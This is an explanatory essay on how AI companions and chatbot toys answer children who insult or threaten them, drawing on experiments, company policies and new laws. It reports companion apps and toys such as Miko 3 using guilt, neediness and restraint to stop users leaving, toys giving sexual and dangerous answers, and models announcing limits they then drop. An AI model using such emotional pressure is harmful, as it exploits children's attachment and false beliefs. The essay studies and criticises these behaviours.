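All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for closeness. The explanation changed what the children believed about Nao, but they felt about as close to it as before. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, pets and imaginary friends, so feeling close to something may not depend on thinking it is human.

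The biggest change was in beliefs about thoughts and emotions, but it may partly reflect memory, since the children had just heard that Nao couldn't be happy when they were asked whether it could be. The researchers foresaw this and included broader statements, such as whether Nao was fake or a kind of person. The average for those also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22. But on a nine-point scale from human to machine, children who had heard the explanation still placed Nao at only 6.00, compared with 5.03 for the others.

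The lower trust that came with honesty may be reasonable. The statements used to measure trust included that Nao could keep the child's secrets and that it was honest. Curio's app logs what children say, so a child who trusted one of its toys slightly less with secrets would understand the toy better.

A modern companion can't simply reuse this experiment's explanation. The experimenter told children that Nao could say only what was already in its computer, and demonstrated this by having the child name pizza when Nao could respond only to fries or pancakes. A language model would reply fluently about pizza, and children could reasonably conclude that the rest of the explanation was false too, including the part about feelings. A companion that runs on a language model needs to explain how it can talk about anything and still probably not feel what it describes.

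It also matters who does the explaining. Van Straten and colleagues had an adult explain the robot's limits because children would find her more credible, and because a robot that describes its own limits seems to have self-knowledge, which it was supposed to lack. Research summarised by the British Psychological Society suggests that young children trust or mistrust a robot's statements much as they do a person's, and that their trust depends partly on how much of a mind they think the robot has. A companion that persuades a child it can't think may therefore give the child a reason to doubt whatever it says next.

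Later work from the same Amsterdam research school nevertheless found that a robot can make the point itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or left this out. Children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. In the earlier experiment, children may have trusted Nao less because it seemed to have kept quiet about its limits while an adult revealed them. That can't explain the 2023 result, because this time the robot disclosed its own limits. The disclosure seemed to reduce closeness and trust by making children see the robot as less humanlike.

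Showing children that a person is operating the robot has less effect. In another experiment, van Straten, Peter and Kühne had 168 children aged 7 to 10 meet Nao once, and varied whether they could see that somebody was operating it and whether the robot described itself. Children who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike. But neither change affected whether they thought it was alive, how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it.

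None of these experiments involved a child insulting a robot and asking whether it minded. Each child also met the robot only once, and in the 2020 experiment the reminders came more than once a minute, which is too often for a toy used at home. The experiments still suggest that an 8-year-old who asks about feelings needs an answer about feelings, because "I'm a machine" doesn't tell the child whether the robot has any.

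### What developers tell their models to say

For adults, two of the largest developers have chosen answers that express uncertainty about whether the model is conscious. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, told them in its October 2025 version not to make confident claims about having or lacking consciousness and not to raise the subject unprompted. OpenAI gave three sample answers to "Are you conscious?" It accepted one that described the debate and said the model was "quite uncertain", and rejected a firm yes and a firm no. OpenAI said this approach reflected the scientific consensus and was safer for people learning about AI.

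OpenAI classed the rule as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, so a developer's instructions or even the context of a conversation can override it. That is reasonable when a child wants to play a pretend game about sad dragons. But a toymaker who uses OpenAI's model may also override the rule just by writing a persona that has feelings.

Anthropic also leaves the question open in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. According to the company, the document calls for Claude to be honest and expresses uncertainty about whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude's welfare matters morally nor to "dismiss it out of hand". In the same passage, Anthropic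 says that if Claude does experience something like satisfaction or discomfort, this matters to the company. OpenAI's text is mainly a rule about what to tell users, while Anthropic's also covers how the company should treat the model.

OpenAI has since made its rule stricter for teenagers. In December 2025, it introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that, under an August update, the model is not to use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that OpenAI's head of youth and families said the model shouldn't call itself a friend either.

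This rule forbids the model from hinting that it has feelings but doesn't require it to deny them. That makes sense if the main danger is that a lonely 15-year-old becomes attached to a chatbot. But it makes the October sample answer awkward, because "I'm quite uncertain" is accurate, yet a teenager who hopes the chatbot cares could take it as a hint that it does. "Probably not, and you shouldn't treat what I say about it as evidence" would satisfy both rules better.

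Some people who think about AI consciousness would object to a firmer denial. On the forum LessWrong, Diacoumis welcomed OpenAI's move away from flat denials, since nobody knows whether AI could be conscious. Diacoumis also argued that if a model did have experiences, training it to deny them would be a serious ethical matter. The chance that a model has experiences may be small, but it is a reason to prefer "probably not" to "definitely not" when the child is old enough to understand the difference.

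*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* distinguishes a model that expresses uncertainty because training rewarded it from one that has considered the reasons and reached the same view. Anthropic published instructions telling some 2025 versions of Claude to treat their own consciousness as an open question, so Claude's saying so added little to what the company had already said. A child who asks a companion whether it hurts is, in practice, getting an answer from the company that trained it, though both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents intend.

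### Answers for a 4-, an 8- and a 14-year-old

No experiment has compared different answers to "does it hurt?" at these three ages, so what follows is partly judgement. The experiments on what robots lack included only children aged 7 to 10, and OpenAI's principles start at age 13. No direct test covers 4-year-olds, and neither document has a rule for them.

A 4-year-old squeezes a talking bear and asks whether it hurts. The bear could answer, "No, squeezing doesn't hurt me. I'm a toy. It would hurt a kitten." This is true of a scripted toy, and practically certain for one that runs on a language model, because the question is about squeezing. The "no" matters more than "I'm a toy", since the children who heard stories about Drew tended to think that even an ordinary toy bear could be hurt a little. Mentioning the kitten tells the child who does get hurt, though a 4-year-old might conceivably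 squeeze a kitten to find out.

If the child has called the bear stupid and asks whether it is sad, "No, I don't get sad like you do" is a fair simplification. It is firmer than OpenAI's guideline for adults would allow, but adults also leave out unlikely possibilities when they talk to small children. "Grown-ups aren't sure whether computers have feelings" would be more exact, but a 4-year-old could well remember only that the bear might have feelings.

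An 8-year-old can understand more about how the companion works: "I don't think so. I'm a computer program that learned to talk from things people wrote, so I can sound sad without being sad." "I don't think so" leaves a little room for doubt. The rest is true of any language model and explains why the companion is convincing. It also addresses feelings directly, which is what seemed to work in the Amsterdam experiments. Van Straten and colleagues note that children get better at telling real from unreal in the media at about 8 or 9, so they should be able to understand the difference between sounding sad and being sad. A scripted toy should say something else, perhaps "No, somebody recorded that 'ow' for me to play."

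An 8-year-old may well follow up with "So can I say anything I want to you?" The companion has already told the truth about its feelings, but it still has to decide what it will go along with. That is a separate question, and it would be a mistake to invent pain to justify setting a limit.

A 14-year-old can handle hearing what the evidence shows: "Probably not, but nobody can prove it. I learned from people's writing, so I could say 'that hurt' whether or not it did. In a 2024 survey, most AI researchers thought it very unlikely that AI could feel anything yet, though many expect that it will one day." All of this is accurate, although the survey will become outdated. The answer also fits the aim in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) of neither talking down to teenagers nor treating them as adults.

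Some 14-year-olds will argue that programmed feelings are still feelings, as one who met Momo did. Saying "I'm only a program" doesn't answer that argument. The companion can agree that a program might in principle have feelings and ask what would show that this one does. If the teenager already seems to be looking for signs that the companion loves them, it should leave out the last part of the answer, about what researchers expect one day.

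Some teenagers who torment chatbots are trying to make them despair. The results from Berg and colleagues suggest that the right prompt could get a chatbot to switch from denying inner experience to describing it vividly. Developers would need to check that the chatbot answers truthfully when asked once politely and still does so after 20 hostile attempts to change its answer.

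## When does a reply manipulate the child?

A reply manipulates a child when it works by exploiting a false belief, guilt, fear or attachment instead of giving the child reasons to weigh. "Please don't drown me, I'm scared!" is usually manipulative, because it works only on a child who thinks the toy can be scared. "Water would break my speaker" gives the child a reason, and the child can decide whether a broken toy matters to them. Companion apps and talking toys have both used guilt and affection on people who were trying to leave. Lawmakers have started to ban this, but they were mostly concerned with goodbyes and emotional dependency, so the rules often don't cover a toy that begs for its life.

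### True statements that manipulate and false ones that don't

Suppose a child is about to put a toy away and the toy says, "Nobody has talked to me since Tuesday." Even if this is true, it manipulates a child who stays because they imagine the toy alone and miserable. The toy never claimed to be lonely, but its remark keeps the child there only because the child infers that it is.

Suppose a child playing pirates throws a plush parrot off the sofa, and the parrot shouts, "Help, I'm drowning!" This is false but harmless, because the child set up the game and can see that the parrot is on the carpet.

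Making a child feel bad isn't always manipulation. A boy who has shoved his sister off a swing should feel a little guilty, because she really is hurt. A whimpering toy makes a child feel the same guilt about an injury that almost certainly never happened.

Manipulation, like deception, does not require intent. A language model may plead for its life because threatened characters do in the stories it learned from. If manipulation required intent, most of what companions do would not count, so it makes more sense to judge a reply by how it influences the child.

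### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The most detailed evidence concerns people who tell a companion they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for replies to a user's goodbye that stir up an emotion such as guilt and try to override the decision to leave by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps, 1,200 in all. No real users were leaving, although the paper calls these real farewells. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the user's side of each short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". The results therefore show how the apps treat new users.

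Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Some of the manipulation on Character.ai may have come from users, who create many of its characters. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no paid extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app is not enough to show that the business model made the difference.

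To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. The participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Part of Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
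|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraining the user | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Suggesting that it is too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
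| Claiming to need the user | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

(A reply could use more than one tactic. The apps also sometimes ignored the goodbye, which the experiment did not test.)

Every manipulative line kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye, though even the most effective one held them for less than two minutes on average. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five lines, often to tell Jessie off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues treat this as part of the case for calling the lines manipulative, since people who stayed for fun would at least have been getting something out of it.

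Guilt explained none of it. But guilt usually depends on some closeness, and these were adults, aged 42 on average, who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. A 6-year-old who has slept beside the same bear for months is in a very different position. Many of the adults were polite to Jessie while refusing to stay. In a sample of those who sent at least one more message, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

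When the chatbot Jessie told one participant that it needed them, they replied, "you're going to stop existing lol". This adult had only been trying to leave, but taunted the chatbot about its death because it had begged. A child who is already testing a toy with threats would be at least as tempted to taunt it if it begged.

The hint was also the tactic that people minded least. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read the same lines and rated them. The needy and restraining lines made people more inclined to stop using the app and to complain about it, but "one more thing" did so no more than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the needy and restraining lines but not the hint, which was the most effective. A toy that answers a threat with "You'll never guess what happens to me underwater!" would be using the same tactic, even though the statement might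 well be true.

### Toys that discourage leaving

U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found milder versions of these tactics in toys. Adults, not children, tested the toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). They bought four AI toys but could get only three to hold a conversation: Miko 3, Curio's Grok and the talking bear Kumma.

Miko 3 produced the strongest reactions. When a researcher asked, "Can I go now?", the robot looked scared, held its hands to its face and rocked from side to side. It then suggested that the researcher ask it to make a square. In another conversation, it answered "I'm going to leave now" with "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." News coverage picked up its remark about feeling very sad, which was less pushy because a researcher had asked how it would feel, though no more accurate.

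When researchers told Miko 3 that they wanted to play with their friends, it sometimes started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had meant this to draw children back. The robot may just have been responding to the word "play", but either way a child who wanted to go outside would be looking at a screen.

Grok was less consistent. It let one researcher go with "Catch you later, space explorer", but told another, "Oh, no. Bummer", and suggested doing something fun together instead. When a researcher asked whether it could be turned off, it said that it loved hanging out with them but that they could press its power button if they needed to. Kumma's goodbyes were milder and included a reminder that it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk. The testers did not count how often each kind of reply came up, so we can't compare its frequency in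 these toys and in the apps.

Miko 3 also gave a "daily bonus" of gems for playing, and some of the activities it suggested needed a paid subscription. Common Sense Media objects that some toys use children's attachment to sell subscriptions. In its poll, 56% of parents said they didn't want an AI toy to be a companion.

PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Those results got more attention than anything the toys said about leaving and soon affected the law.

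### Manipulating a child for their own good

A toy that clings to its user is easy to condemn because the company profits from it, but a robot that manipulates a child for the child's benefit is harder to judge. For example, a robot that helps children practise handwriting might act disturbed whenever a girl slumps over the page, so that she sits up to make it feel better. She avoids a bad habit, and nobody makes money from it.

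It could easily work. In the necklace experiment described earlier, children swapped nearly every bead that made a robot look sad. Parents do the same sort of thing when they tell toddlers that the last carrot on the plate is lonely, and few people worry about it.

The robot is still manipulating her. She sits up because she falsely believes that slouching upsets it, and she learns nothing about why posture matters, so she loses her reason to sit up when the robot is switched off. If she finds out that the robot was never upset, she may also doubt its advice about spelling. The carrot differs mainly in that a toddler will soon stop believing it has feelings, while the robot's face helps keep that belief going.

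The designer could keep the movement without deceiving the girl. The robot might say at the start, "When I droop like this, it means check your back." Its drooping would be a signal, like the beep of a car's parking sensor. The girl would know what the robot was doing, and she could ask why her back mattered or tell it to stop.

A toy that cries when a child hits it works the same way as the posture robot. The maker may sincerely want to teach gentleness, which is a good aim. But the lesson depends on the child believing the toy is in pain, and displays of pain haven't worked especially well on children who are already being cruel. A good aim could justify some manipulation in an emergency, for instance if a child were about to swallow a battery and nothing else would stop them. Even then, a true warning such as "Stop! That can burn your throat" would also be frightening and would probably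 be quicker.

### What the law bans

A Washington State law comes close to banning simulated distress. Governor Bob Ferguson signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. It gives extra protection to users under 18 if the operator knows their age or aims the chatbot at minors. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version with the House's amendments, requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques", including simulating "feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment".

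However, the clause applies only when the user has indicated a wish to end the conversation, cut down on use or delete the account. It clearly covers a toy that sobs when a child says "bye", but probably not one that sobs when a child says "I'm going to drown you", unless a court interprets that threat as a wish to end the conversation. The listed techniques are examples, so others could count too, but they would have to cause the companion to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the child.

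The bill also requires measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, but it has no similar rule about claims of sentience. The maker of a plush rocket that says it has feelings could argue that the toy broke no rule, because it didn't claim to be human. OpenAI's policy for teenagers, which instructs ChatGPT not to imply that it has feelings, is stricter on this point than Washington's law.

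The law may not cover some toys. It applies to AI systems that can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", and in PIRG's tests Miko 3 usually forgot what a researcher had told it one prompt earlier. The maker of Miko 3, the toy with the most worrying goodbyes, might therefore have the strongest case that the law doesn't apply, although it would have to explain why it advertised the robot as a best friend.

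The law firm Hunton notes that people will be able to sue under the Washington law. Critics think parts of it are too vague for that. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), Reason Foundation told legislators that the bill's definitions were vague and asked for objective, testable requirements. The complaint is fair for the ban on "excessive praise", since nobody knows how much praise is excessive. The rule about goodbyes is much easier to test, because anyone can say goodbye to a toy and write down what happens.

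Other American states have taken different approaches:

- **California.** SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that they are talking to a chatbot and suggest a break every three hours. Morgan Lewis (2026), comparing the states' laws for businesses, points out that California lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon.
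- **New York, chatbots.** In October 2026 the state banned chatbots from pretending to be human with under-18s. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection to companies selling children chatbots that are "pretending to be their friend or more".
- **New York, toys.** Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots on 24 November 2026. Cluley (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, reports that it covers making, distributing and selling them from the end of February 2027, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

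California may soon do something similar. The toynews-online.biz blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) describes a pause on sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January.

New York's toy ban avoids having to define manipulation, because it treats honest and clingy toys alike. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story* links the ban to tests in which toys gave inappropriate answers and told children where to find matches and knives. A ban on sales doesn't remove the toys families already own, and a child can still open a chatbot on a phone. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against blanket bans in general and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and worries about conflicting rules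 across states.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept of manipulation but requires more serious harm. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, among other things, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". It also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with a similar harm requirement. The European Parliament's standard example is a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. A toy that made a 5-year-old feel guilty for an afternoon probably wouldn't be banned, but one that did so every day for a year, until the child stopped seeing friends, might be. De Freitas and colleagues think that manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's account of manipulation, but they don't show that the goodbyes cause significant harm.

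China's rules on human-like AI come closest to covering a reply to a threat. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They therefore seem to cover companion toys.

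An English-language report by the World Internet Conference (2026) lists several bans. Services may not use emotional manipulation to get users to make irrational decisions, or induce emotional dependency that could distort their real relationships. They may not use verbal abuse, which would rule out "You're a horrible child". For minors, they may not generate content that could "trigger extreme emotional responses". A toy that screamed as a child held it under the tap could easily do that. This last rule applies whether or not the child wanted to leave or the maker was trying to keep them there. But it covers only extreme reactions, so a quiet, sad reply that made the child feel guilty might still be legal.

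### Questions to ask about a reply to a threat

A maker who obeyed all these laws could still sell a toy that manipulates children when they threaten it. Four questions help to sort the replies:

1. What does the child have to believe for this reply to work, and is it true?
2. If the reply makes the child feel guilty or afraid, has somebody really been hurt, or is there a real danger?
3. Would it still work if the companion explained what it was trying to do?
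4. Can the child ignore it or switch the companion off without facing another emotional appeal?

No single test settles whether a reply manipulates a child. A reply that stops working once somebody explains it isn't necessarily manipulative, since the same can happen to a joke. It also helps to ask who benefits, because a company should need a stronger justification for a reply that happens to keep children using its product.

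Here is how some possible replies to "I'm going to drown you" come out:

| Reply | Manipulative? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Glug glug! The parrot is sinking!" (in the child's own pirate game) | No | The child knows it is a story and can end it |
| "Water would break my speaker, and then I couldn't talk." | No | It is true, and the child can decide whether it matters |
| "I won't play a drowning game. We can do the pirate story instead." | No | It tells the child plainly what happens next |
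| "No, please! I'm scared of the water!" (outside a game) | Yes | It works only if the child believes in the fear |
| "After all the fun we've had together?" | Yes | It may contain nothing false, but it turns attachment into guilt |
| "You'll never guess what happens if you do." | Yes | It uses curiosity to keep the threat going |
| "Then I'm not your friend any more." | Yes | It makes the child fear losing an affection that the toy probably never had |

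The reply "If you put me in the bath, I'll tell your dad" is hard to classify as manipulative or not. If the toy can't send an alert, the reply is a lie meant to frighten the child. If the toy can, the reply is an honest warning, and the child knows what they are choosing. But it is also a threat, so a maker would need to defend it as a form of discipline.

Tone of voice can also make a reply manipulative. A toy that says "Water would break my speaker" in an even voice is giving the child information, but a trembling voice would turn the same words into a plea. Makers therefore need to listen to the replies as well as read them. They could adapt the method De Freitas and colleagues used to study how companions respond to goodbyes, by threatening the companion 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and counting how often it begs.

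## How well do calm replies work?

The best-supported calm reply is a short refusal followed at once by a new topic. In a large experiment with real users of a voice assistant, 92% of those who got only a polite refusal said something offensive again, compared with 47% of those who also got a new topic. Explaining tends to work when parents do it with their children, but it usually relies on somebody having been hurt. Ending the conversation can work if the break is short and the child knows what it is for. The voice-assistant experiments involved adults, or people whose ages the researchers didn't know, so their results may not hold for a 7-year-old.

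### Ignoring and deflecting

A child who gets silence after "you're stupid" may assume that the toy hasn't heard, and say it again, louder.

Deflecting at least shows that the toy is working, and the Curio toys did it constantly. Dangol and colleagues report that when Elias and Owen asked theirs whether it had chocolate on its face, it answered, "my favorite candy is you". When they laughed, it said it was glad to have made them smile. Other toys kept going back to stock questions such as "What would you like to do today?", which the children took as a sign that the toys weren't listening.

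Deflection didn't stop the boys from teasing, but it did much better in an experiment on Alexa that Li, Soylu and Manning describe in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (2021). Customers who said "let's chat" could reach the researchers' chatbot. Between May and August 2020, when a user said one of 500 common offensive phrases, or something ending in one, the bot picked a type of reply at random and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers collected 13,276 offensive conversations and counted how often the user was offensive again after the first reply.

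| Reply | Example | Conversations | Offensive again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95% |
| Refuse | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 92% |
| Object, then change the topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a question about music | 1,859 | 47% |
| Refuse, then change the topic | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 1,759 | 47% |
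| Sympathise, then change the topic | "If I could talk about it I would", then a question about music | 1,814 | 43% |

When the reply introduced a new topic, users who offended again also took longer to do so, about seven turns instead of one. Adding the user's name to a refusal with a new topic brought the figure down to 41%, but adding it to a refusal alone had no effect.

A question about musicians gives people something to answer, while a bare refusal gives them nothing to respond to except the refusal. "Why did you say that?" may have done worst because it directs the user back to the offensive remark. An honest answer might even require repeating the offensive word, which the software would then count as a new offence.

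The Alexa bot always acknowledged the remark before moving on, while the Curio toys changed the subject without acknowledging the rudeness. That could be why the children kept pushing, but Li and colleagues never tested changing the subject without an acknowledgement, so it isn't clear how much that part matters.

The competition that hosted the bot didn't allow the researchers to collect users' ages. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. Somebody who wants sexual talk from Alexa may give up when the bot won't provide it, but a child who calls a rocket stupid to see what happens may find the refusal interesting.

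### What adults approve of, and what makes them feel guilty

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) studied what people think a machine should say to abuse, which is easier to measure than whether a reply changes behaviour. They searched 600,000 conversations with American customers, found abuse in about 5%, and condensed it into 109 typical remarks, all sexual harassment. They tried these on Alexa, Siri and other chatbots and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 people recruited online rated how acceptable the replies would be at work.

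Raters most liked polite refusals such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", which averaged 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1. Silence came second at 0.445, and telling the user off scored 0.423. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) came last. The averages fall within a narrow range, and some rankings differed by age. Raters aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second, while those aged 45 and over ranked them last.

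The reply these raters liked best is almost the same as the one that failed 92% of the time on Alexa. The raters judged whether a reply was appropriate, and a dignified refusal can be appropriate without stopping anyone. Cercas Curry and Rieser themselves say that the real test is whether the abuse stops.

Hyojin Chin and colleagues (2020) studied how an agent's replies affect the person abusing it. Adult participants dealt in turn with an agent that avoided the abuse, one that responded with empathy and one that counterattacked. After each session they reported how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent, and rated it the most capable. They thought the avoiding agent was the least appropriate and least competent.

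The researchers counted more guilt as a success because earlier work had linked guilt to less aggression, but they didn't measure whether anyone became less abusive. As Cercas Curry and Rieser pointed out about an earlier version of the experiment, the participants had also been told to insult the agents, so they may not have wanted to.

Guilt is a poor goal for a children's companion, because a reply that makes a child feel guilty about hurting a toy is manipulative. Making toys sound wounded on the basis of Chin's result would be a mistake.

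On Alexa, the sympathetic reply sided with the user's wish to talk about something the bot couldn't discuss. It did slightly better than a plain refusal followed by a new topic, but Li and colleagues say they need more data to be sure. A toy could sympathise with a child in the same way by saying, "I keep interrupting you. That's annoying." Children had good reason to be annoyed with the Curio toys, and a reply like this is true even if the toy has no feelings.

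### Explaining when nobody has been hurt

In research on parents, explanation has a better record than threats or coldness. For *Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors* (2022), Yavuz, Dys and Malti surveyed the caregivers of 301 Canadian children aged 4, 6 and 8. The caregivers said how they would respond if, for example, their child damaged something a friend treasured. They also rated how sympathetic their child was and how readily they shared and helped.

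Parents who favoured induction had more sympathetic children, and the more sympathetic children were more helpful. This held at all three ages. The link was about as strong at 4 as at 8, although psychologists have often thought children need to reach a certain stage before such explanations make sense to them.

Parents who said they would tell their child they were disappointed had more sympathetic 6- and 8-year-olds, but not more sympathetic 4-year-olds. Yavuz and colleagues suggest that disappointment leaves a child to work out who was upset and why. Induction tells the child both, as in this example from University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM study reveals new insights on impact of disciplining children*: "Johnny is crying, and the reason is you hit him." A toy that says "I expected better of you" is therefore unlikely to work on a 4-year-old, and the statement would also be untrue.

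Power assertion and love withdrawal had no clear link with sympathy or helpfulness. Most of the parents reported using very little of either form of discipline, so the survey was unlikely to detect any harm. Most earlier studies of older children had linked harsh discipline to less sympathy.

The survey can't show that explaining made the children kinder. Sympathetic children may be easier to reason with, and the same parent described both the discipline and the child. Self-control also seemed to matter more than explanation, especially early on. At age 4, its link with helpfulness through sympathy was about three times as strong as the link for explaining. An overexcited small child may have trouble stopping however good the explanation is, and giving the child something else to do might help more.

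Induction, which means explaining to a child how their behavior affects others, is also harder for a companion because it relies on pointing to a victim. An adult can point out that Johnny is crying, but a toy rocket doesn't cry. If the companion can't honestly say it was hurt, it can explain three other things instead.

A companion can talk about how a person would feel, for example by saying "If you said that to a kid in your class, they'd probably feel awful." This is true, and the child can check it against experience. The child is likely to answer, correctly, "But I didn't say it to a kid." Robovie's scolding made a similar point in difficult sentences and had no significant effect. A companion should probably say no more than one short sentence of this kind.

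The toy can also cite a rule, provided that the rule exists. It can truthfully say "I don't play games about hurting" if its maker has built it that way. "In this house we don't say stupid" is true only if a parent has said so, and a child can check by asking them. A maker could let parents enter a few rules in the app for the toy to cite.

Damage is the easiest reason to explain. Water would break the speaker, and a new toy costs money. Children seem ready to accept this reason, since most of the younger children in Shen's study objected to hitting even a basic phone. But it doesn't apply to calling a chatbot stupid, because words don't damage it. It could also backfire with a child like Joon, who thought his toy was overpriced and wanted to be rid of it. Telling him that water would break it might show him how to do that.

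### Setting a limit

In the Alexa experiment, the reply closest to setting a limit objected to the remark and then changed the topic. Users were offensive again in 47% of those conversations, the same rate as when the bot said it would rather not talk about it and then changed the topic. Since objecting neither improved users' behaviour nor provoked them, a maker can have the companion say what was wrong without expecting more trouble, at least from users like these. Li and colleagues see a reason to do so, because they worry that a bot which never points out an offence teaches people that such remarks go unnoticed.

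The objection wasn't quite a limit, since the bot didn't say what would happen next. Today's language models differ a great deal in whether they say this. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026. They gave each model a harmless task, such as fixing some code, and then sent five increasingly abusive messages. They did this 48 times for each model, half in English and half in Chinese.

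By the fifth message, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had said in half of its conversations that it was leaving for good, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 31%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never said this and always offered to help later, but it objected to how the user treated it in 47 of 48 conversations and continued the task in only 7. xAI's Grok 4.5 continued the task in 44 of 48.

Gemini's replies never mentioned the abuse. A typical one was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", which could puzzle a child who didn't know what they had done wrong. Claude's usual reply is closer to setting a limit, because it identifies the problem and leaves the user free to resume the conversation.

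A model may also say it is leaving without actually leaving. In four conversations, a model said at the fourth message that it was finished. The researchers' script continued with another insult, and in three of the four the model didn't repeat that it was leaving. A child who notices this learns that the limit goes away if they keep pushing.

A toy may behave quite differently from these models, because Guey and colleagues gave them no persona or instructions, as a toymaker would. No model left the conversation during the first three messages, so one or two insults from a child wouldn't have been enough to make one leave. But the same provocation can lead to very different replies depending on which model the maker buys, so a maker who wants a consistent limit has to write one and test it.

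Setting limits could strengthen a child's belief that the companion has feelings, a belief an honest companion is trying to correct. None of these figures measure that effect. *No, I Won't Do That* (Maj, Grzybowicz and Kopeć, 2024) showed schoolchildren a demonstration in which a robot behaved either assertively or submissively, and the children who saw the assertive robot thought of it as more human. A machine that says no sounds as if it has a will of its own. "I'm made not to play hurting games" is clumsier than "I don't want to", but it describes the toy more accurately.

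### Ending the conversation

The best evidence for stopping play comes from Shelly, the robot tortoise that hid in its shell. A chatbot can't hide, so it has to say that the conversation is over or stop accepting messages.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations. The company meant it for extreme cases, including persistent requests for sexual material involving children, according to Jackson (2025) in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation* says Claude may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can't add to that chat, but can start another immediately or go back and edit an earlier message. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*,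 reports that Claude is also not supposed to end a chat if somebody seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

The stated reason for the feature is the model's own welfare, not teaching users to behave better. Parisi (2025), in *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*, quotes the company as looking for "low-cost interventions" to reduce risks to that welfare, though it is unsure whether such welfare is possible.

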